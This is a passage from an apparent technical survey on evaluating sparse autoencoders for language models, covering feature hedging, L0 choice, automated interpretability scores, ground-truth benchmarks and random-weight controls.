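Absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse, but in SAEs with too few latents, the pressure to be accurate causes a different distortion, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in their 2025 paper *Feature Hedging*. Suppose an SAE with one latent and no offsets has to reconstruct two perpendicular features of length 1, a general feature and its special case. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the special case on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the SAE misses the special case, and the average squared error is 0.10. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the special case, the SAE does slightly worse on the common inputs and much better on the rare ones, and the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore settles on a latent that mixes the two features.

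A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as an untilted one would be. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other instead.

To look for hedging in real language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones. They shifted more than chance would explain at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger in small dictionaries. Enlarging an SAE therefore reduces hedging, but it also encourages absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because the small inner groups that protect them from absorption behave like small SAEs and hedge more.

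### Choosing the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, roughly the number of features present on an average input, and that training rewards an SAE with a lower L0 for mixing features. Frontier plots, however, cover a range of L0 values and treat each as a legitimate choice.

They tested this on artificial activations made from 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. They built one SAE by hand with the correct directions and trained another, allowing each only 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a lower MSE than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), although its latents were mixtures of features that tended to occur together. Mixing lowers the error because one active latent can then represent several features that the SAE has too few active latents to represent separately. With 11 active latents, training recovered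 the features exactly. With fewer, a frontier plot would lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

An L0 that is too high can also make an SAE recover fewer features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a synthetic test with 128 features, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

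Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best clue is the similarity between dictionary directions, which mixing increases. In their toy models, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may well be too sparse. But similarity often changes little over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out very low values than for picking the best one.

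An earlier finding from a 2024 progress update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team fits this account. The team discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and used a stronger method to choose which latents to activate. Dictionaries from SAEs with a high L0 gave better reconstructions than those from sparser SAEs, even when the new method could use only a few latents. Training for extreme sparsity had apparently damaged the dictionary directions themselves.

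### Why researchers still use it

The same DeepMind team later regretted using the error-against-sparsity frontier to guide much of its work in 2024. The team thought a perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never realistic. Nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error meant, how low it needed to be, or how to infer from it what an SAE could do. The team had found designs with better scores but felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

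Converting the error into lost compute answers only part of this complaint, because it measures how much of a model's ability is missing from the reconstruction but not which part. The missing part could be obscure facts or the reasoning that an investigator wants to see. An SAE can also score well while finding almost none of the features. In one synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered 3 of 3,200 features.

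The case for MSE is mostly practical. It takes almost no extra computation, because training computes it anyway, and researchers can compare it between papers that use the same model, layer, dictionary size and L0. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that no other metric separated different SAEs as clearly with so little fluctuation during training. MSE is also related to other things researchers care about. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and enlarged their SAEs, lower MSE went with a smaller increase in the model's prediction loss, along a smooth curve. Their larger SAEs also generally did better on other tests, such as whether a single latent could detect a known concept.

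Chanin points out that a stable measure isn't necessarily valid, since an arbitrary calculation can be perfectly repeatable. High reconstruction error means that an SAE leaves out much of the activation, even if its latents look sensible. But an SAE with low error can still have absorption, hedging or the wrong L0, so a slightly better frontier isn't enough to show that a new design has better latents.

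## Scoring how well features can be explained

Researchers also test whether an SAE's latents can be explained. Rating latents by hand is slow, and an SAE can have millions of them. In 2023, an OpenAI project used language models to automate this work for neurons. One model describes a unit after seeing text that activates it, and another tries to predict the unit's activity from the description. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of those predictions.

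### How researchers calculate the scores

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure for SAEs:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 short passages that activate it, and mark the active tokens.
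3. Ask a language model, the explainer, to describe the pattern in a sentence or so.
4. Give the description and some other passages to a second model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the latent's activity.
5. Compare the predictions with the record.

There are three common versions of the scorer's task.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent is active on each token | Correlation between predicted and real strengths |
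| Detection | Whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | Accuracy over active and inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | Accuracy over correctly and incorrectly marked passages |

If a stands for the real strengths and â for the predicted ones, the simulation score is their Pearson correlation:

simulation = covariance(a, â) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of â)

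A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are no help. For detection and fuzzing, many papers use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives answered "yes" + share of negatives answered "no")

Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is "the word 'bank'". This description can score very well at fuzzing, where the scorer only has to recognise that "bank" is the right token to mark. It scores worse at detection if the test includes passages that use "bank" in the financial sense.

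Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than simulation. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents by detection costs about $590 with an open Llama model as the scorer.

### Vague descriptions and easy negatives

Suppose a latent activates on the names of disease-causing bacteria. One explainer describes it correctly, and another labels it "medical text". The detection test has 10 passages that name such bacteria and 10 that don't, and the scorer applies each description perfectly.

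| Passages without bacteria | Score for "disease-causing bacteria" | Score for "medical text" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on non-medical subjects | 100% | 100% |
| 5 non-medical, 5 medical | 100% | 75% |
| 10 medical | 100% | 50% |

The same vague description of the same latent scores perfectly in the first test and no better than chance in the last. Randomly chosen negatives usually resemble those in the first row, because most text isn't medical. If one passage in 50 is medical and one in 10,000 activates the latent, the description "medical text" flags 200 of every 10,000 passages, only one of which activates the latent.

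Some recent evaluations therefore include harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses near misses for half the negatives and compares each score with a floor, the score of a description written for a different latent.

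The choice of positives also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations tend to be precise but miss its weaker ones. A test that uses only the strongest activations cannot reveal these misses. Descriptions written from the whole range cover more but can become too broad to be useful. Huben and colleagues mixed strongly activating passages with random ones because they scored each latent on only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small would seldom activate it strongly. The JumpReLU paper, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), scored descriptions on the same passages the explainer had seen, so its scores don't measure how well the descriptions work on new text.

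The layout of a passage can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most positives were 17-token excerpts with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that Neuronpedia used as scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counted the marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

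A fuzzing score of 0.84 on these tests is therefore weak evidence for a description. The scorers may not have relied on the middle-token rule, though, because they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also ran a simulation test on excerpts cut at random positions, where one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations. When the descriptions were shuffled between latents, the correlation fell to 0.01, so the model was using the descriptions.

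### Three meanings of a high score

A high score most directly means that a short description is enough to predict when a latent is active. It doesn't establish that the latent stands for one concept or that the model uses it, though people often take the score as evidence for these claims.

A latent that mixes two unrelated things can still have a short, accurate description, such as "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles." A description can also score well while missing half the mixture. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, suppose that such a latent is active on 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample of text probably mentions neither Socrates nor Los Angeles. In that case, a scorer given the description "Socrates" will predict no activity anywhere and be right every time. Adding examples where the latent is active exposes the error only if some of them mention Los Angeles.

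The score is also weak evidence of whether the model uses a latent, because the scorer only predicts which inputs activate it. Even SAEs trained on models with random parameters can score well. A latent can also have a clear effect on the output but score badly. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern. The neuron that promotes "John" after both password-cracking and Gospel prompts is similar.

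Paulo and colleagues introduced an intervention score to find such latents. They amplify a latent while the model generates text, then measure how much the altered text raises the probability a scorer assigns to the latent's description, compared with normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Discarding every latent with a low fuzzing score would therefore remove some that are easy to understand from their effects.

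### How much the pipeline affects the score

Papers use these scores to compare SAE designs, but they often use different texts, explainers and prompts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored SAE latents from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They varied one thing at a time:

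- the source of the text (two general web collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of passages (five draws, each taking 10 of a latent's 100 most strongly activating passages)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases)
- the SAE design (ReLU, BatchTopK or Matryoshka)

They then estimated the percentage of the variance in scores that came from each source.

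| Source of variance | Simulation, Pythia | Detection, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 38 | 60 | 39 | 46 |
| Draw | 50 | 20 | 47 | 17 |
| Explainer | 5 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Wording | 4 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| SAE design | 2 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The paper's main text gives different figures for a few of these, such as 59% instead of 50% for the share of simulation variance on Pythia that comes from the draw of passages. With either set of figures, the SAE design accounts for much less of the variance than the other choices combined. Some of the variation between texts may reflect real differences, since a latent for legal language could be easier to describe from one collection than from another, but the draw of passages is arbitrary.

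Van der Ben and colleagues also calculated a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within the same latent)

The study counts any reliability below 0.5 as poor. Across draws, simulation's reliability was about zero on both models, and detection's was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. One Pythia latent got almost the same description in all five draws, something like "algebraic equations and variable assignments", yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Paraphrasing made little difference to simulation and detection, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier comparison, had reliabilities of only 0.24 and 0.27.

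Part of this instability may be specific to the experiment. An average over more than 200 Pythia latents should hardly change between random draws, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. The third draw was highest and the fifth lowest on both models. This suggests that something common to all the latents changed from draw to draw, perhaps because they shared a random seed. The printed simulation prompt also specifies one number per passage, although the paper defines simulation as a correlation over tokens. If the experiments used that prompt, each score depended on very few predictions.

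The detection score uses only 10 positive and 10 negative passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation between latents in this experiment. More test passages would reduce the effect of each answer.

The order of the latents was also unstable, which a shift common to all of them would not explain. Across draws, the ten latents with the best simulation scores overlapped no more than expected by chance. So a small difference between two SAE designs, measured with one draw from one collection of text, is not good evidence that either is better. The small share of variance due to SAE design could also mean that the three designs are about equally easy to explain.

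### Mixing and redundancy in dominant latents

Most evaluations average the score over a sample of latents, weighting each equally. But some latents matter much more to an explanation than others. Zhang and Wang examined SAEs with thousands of latents each and found that the 10 most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

Zhang and Wang argue that an SAE should provide a set of "atomic interpretable units", which people can use to explain an activation without breaking the units down further. They derive five requirements:

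1. No two latents stand for the same concept.
2. Every concept has a latent.
3. Each latent stands for one concept.
4. No latent is permanently inactive.
5. Few latents are active on any one input.

Explained variance and L0 already serve as rough measures for the second and fifth. For the first and third, Zhang and Wang give special attention to dominant latents. A latent's dominance on an input x is its share of the total activation:

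dominance of latent i = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …)

They average this over inputs and sort the latents into four groups. Their test gives the scorer a description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range. The scorer must put all three in order of activation, and a random guess is right one time in six. This is stricter than a yes-or-no test. For 80 artificial latents, they compared a correct description with one that swapped the middle and high levels. The correct description scored higher for all 80 on the ranking test, but for at most 22 on the yes-or-no tests.

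Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was about 6 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5 for TopK, but was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. The overall gap of 2.3 points is small, and dominant latents might just be harder to put into words, so Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. In these SAEs, dominant latents were less likely to stay within a single concept, which is better evidence that they mix concepts. Dominance measures a share of activation, and a strongly active latent may have little effect on the output, so Zhang and Wang may be wrong to describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation.

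The evidence of redundancy is more striking. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their dictionary directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average active latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction separately to the model's activations, both raised the logit of the target word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

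Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for cases where several latents write nearly the same thing into the model but are active in different contexts. Each latent may be easy to describe from its inputs, so an ordinary score could be high for all of them. Someone tracing the model's computation would then see several unrelated causes instead of one direction with several triggers.

### Interpretability scores and steering

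If easily explained latents were also useful for steering a model, researchers could use the score to choose SAEs for that purpose. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820.

For each SAE, they scored 1,000 latents with a detection test and used 100 of them for steering. Following AxBench, a steering benchmark, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

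steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A latent that forces cake into every sentence but ruins the grammar therefore scores badly.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this relationship may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero.

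Many latents barely affect a model's output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents that have larger effects. They amplified each latent, measured how much the probability of the model's top next token changed, and kept groups of latents that caused large changes. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33, still low given the maximum of 2. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

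One would expect this if the two scores measure different parts of an SAE. Detection tests predictions of when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Steering depends on how the latent's dictionary direction affects the model. But the experiment compared whole SAEs, so within a single SAE, the latents with better descriptions could still be easier to steer with.

### Searching and sorting latents

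The scores are still useful. Wang and colleagues expect descriptions to help with tasks such as filtering data, and van der Ben and colleagues regard automated scoring as the most scalable way to assess individual latents. Nobody can read the activating passages for a million latents, but a researcher can search their descriptions for a few dozen that might concern deception. Scores help researchers remove descriptions that clearly don't work. For this first pass, Paulo and colleagues suggest an even cheaper method that compares numerical summaries of the description and the passages and costs about $50 per 100,000 latents.

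Sorting latents roughly is easier than finding the best ten. When Chen scored 49 latents on both the centred and the randomly cut excerpts, the scores were higher on the centred ones, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. A researcher who plans to read the passages and test each candidate by steering can tolerate a rough ranking. Omissions are more serious because a relevant latent with the wrong description may never appear in the search results.

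## Testing the metrics with known answers and random controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have low reconstruction error even if it has learned the wrong dictionary, and a short description can predict a latent's activations even if the latent mixes concepts. To test these metrics, researchers need cases where they already know what the result should be. They can apply SAEs to activations with a known structure and check whether the SAEs that score better also recover that structure better. They can also replace learned parameters with random numbers and check whether the score falls.

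### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The lists don't include the positions of the pieces, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board from the activations of both models. The researchers therefore had a list of facts that the activations contain, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128.

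They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them with two measures based on F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the fact is true, and recall is the share of true cases on which the latent is active. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single latent for each fact. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each fact. It uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, it predicts the fact whenever any of those latents is active, then calculates F1 for the whole board.

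Suppose four latents respond to four different arrangements of pieces, all with a knight on f3, and each arrangement accounts for a quarter of the positions with a knight there. Each latent has precision 1 and recall 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage for this fact is also 0.4, even though the four latents together detect the knight every time.

| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
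|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but many facts had no reliable latent of their own. The older measures, loss recovered and L0, agreed fairly well with the board scores. The SAEs with the best board scores lay at the bend of the frontier between the two older measures, where more active latents add little to loss recovered. However, increasing the SAE's size from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both board scores without improving the older measures.

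The answer key still depends on human choices. Karvonen and colleagues chose which facts to include, and their categories didn't quite match the models'. Latents usually tracked "my king" and "your king" instead of the white king and the black king, so the researchers used only positions just before White's move. If they hadn't noticed this, the SAEs would have scored badly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

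### Synthetic activations

Many earlier tests on artificial activations had fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their program makes each activation in four steps:

1. It chooses which features are present. The chance ranges from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and some features tend to occur together.
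2. It removes any feature whose parent is absent. Two-thirds of the features belong to family trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal", and only one child of each parent can be present at a time.
3. It gives each remaining feature a random strength.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them all up, along with a constant vector.

Each activation contains 34 features on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features.

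The benchmark has two ground-truth scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the paired directions. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature whose direction it matches best, averaged over latents.

Both scores would show that the absorbed dictionary from the "short" example is wrong, even though it reconstructed every activation perfectly and was sparser than the correct one. Its first direction, s, has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true s, but its second, (s + t)/√2, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with t, so its MCC is 0.85. Its "starts with S" latent is active on 8 of the 10 relevant tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.89.

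Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before looking for the next. They explained the most variance, so they would have ranked first on a frontier plot, but they recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance and recovered the features even less well, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

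The best SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes were trained with labels and the SAE average covers whichever features the latents happened to match. But the probes' scores do show that the activations contained the information needed to detect those common features. Chanin has since used the benchmark to audit other SAE metrics.

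Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler but more crowded test. They placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present on each sample and no correlations between them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity were both correct. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

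When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only the 3 mentioned earlier, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although these three designs each explained roughly two-thirds of the variance. TopK's result shows that the features were recoverable, so the other designs had learned something else. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

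In a more realistic version, features ranged from very common (6% of samples) to extremely rare (about 3 samples in a million). All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Some rare features may have been impossible to learn, since about a third of them appeared in fewer than one sample in 10,000. But that doesn't explain why TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs, which explained about as much variance.

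The two groups disagree about which design is best, even on the same benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka recovered features worst. With k = 100, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.38 for Matryoshka, 0.49 for BatchTopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.83 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The groups used different scores and training settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Ground truth lets researchers grade a particular SAE, but the ranking of designs can still depend on training settings.

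### Saliency maps and the first random controls

Random controls were used earlier in research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular types of saliency map depended on the classifier at all. One test replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. Another trained the classifier on shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones.

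Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the score for a class, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop barely changed when the weights became random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so anyone judging by eye could easily have trusted these maps.

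Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so black pixels, which have a value of 0, get zero importance whatever the model's weights are. As a result, the bird's shape was still visible after randomisation. But the signs of the importance values became unrelated to the original ones, so the test result depended on whether the researchers took signs into account.

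Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images alone could produce a failure. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in each image. A correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too. Similar maps would then provide little evidence about the method.

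Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. In one, each image combined photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the classifier had to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained classifier, but highlighted both objects for one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had shown that the method could be insensitive to the model, and this result showed that the insensitivity depended partly on the task. A random control is most informative when the correct maps for the real and random models differ.

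### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
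- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word never has the same vector twice

They scored 100 latents for each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. Scores on the first three altered versions were often close to those on the trained model, while the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Explained variance followed a broadly similar pattern. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that the scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Loss recovered isn't useful in this test because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

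A random network can preserve sparse structure that was already in its input. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Text is sparse in this sense because most words are rare. One latent from an untrained Pythia model responded to the word "papers" and was easy to describe accurately. Its score was correct, but recognising "papers" needed no training. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

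They did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a latent's activation that fall on each token across its strongest examples. A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not of randomised ones, whose latents mostly responded to one word or a few. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the meaningless latents from the version with fresh random vectors also had it. Latents with both high entropy and a good description appeared only in trained models.

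The board-game results show that, to pass this test, a metric must give little credit to latents that only recognise single tokens. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so these latents are almost useless for reconstructing it, and SAEs on a random model scored 0.01. An average of fuzzing scores, however, gives full credit to latents that recognise single words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that these averages cannot show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained models.

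### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained three kinds of control:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's templates keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
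- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs at an L0 of 160. Besides explained variance, they tested sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they picked the one or five latents that best separated examples of a concept from other text and trained a small classifier on them. Random guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, they copied selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

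Each cell below gives the score for BatchTopK, then JumpReLU.

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B, layer 12** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.62 |
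| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| **Gemma 2 2B, layer 19** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.51, 0.51 |
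| **Llama 3 8B, layer 16** | | | | |
| Fully trained | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.52, 0.52 |

For the frozen decoders, the researchers drew random directions that matched the overall spread of the real activations. This method failed completely for JumpReLU on Llama, so the table gives the result for evenly distributed directions in that case.

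They also measured automated interpretability on 200 latents per SAE, in a single run at layer 12 of Gemma. BatchTopK scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This test is easy because the inactive passages were random.

According to the paper's summary, the controls match fully trained SAEs, but no single control equalled the fully trained BatchTopK SAE on every measure. The headline figures use whichever control did best on each one. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

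Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests over three training runs. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the other 19 comparisons.

### What matching a control shows

If an SAE with a frozen part scores as well as a fully trained one, the score isn't evidence that training found anything meaningful in that part. That part of the fully trained SAE may still be meaningful, since good and bad dictionaries can score the same on a weak test.

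Probing uses only the encoder, so freezing the decoder leaves the relevant part free to learn, and freezing the encoder is the more suitable control. At layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, which is 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 above chance for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. That is still a high score for a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by luck, and the test selects the best match.

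Editing also depends on the decoder's directions. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the chosen one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 at layer 12 is therefore close to no edit, and training the directions made a large difference. At the other two sites, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The controls matched them because none of the edits worked, so these results are no more informative than maps of a lone digit on a black background.

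The soft-frozen decoder needs the most care, because it still learns. At the limit of 0.8, each direction has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u can be any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach 0.6 with a feature of its choice, about 30 times as much. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent doesn't need to be that close to carry a good deal of information about the feature.

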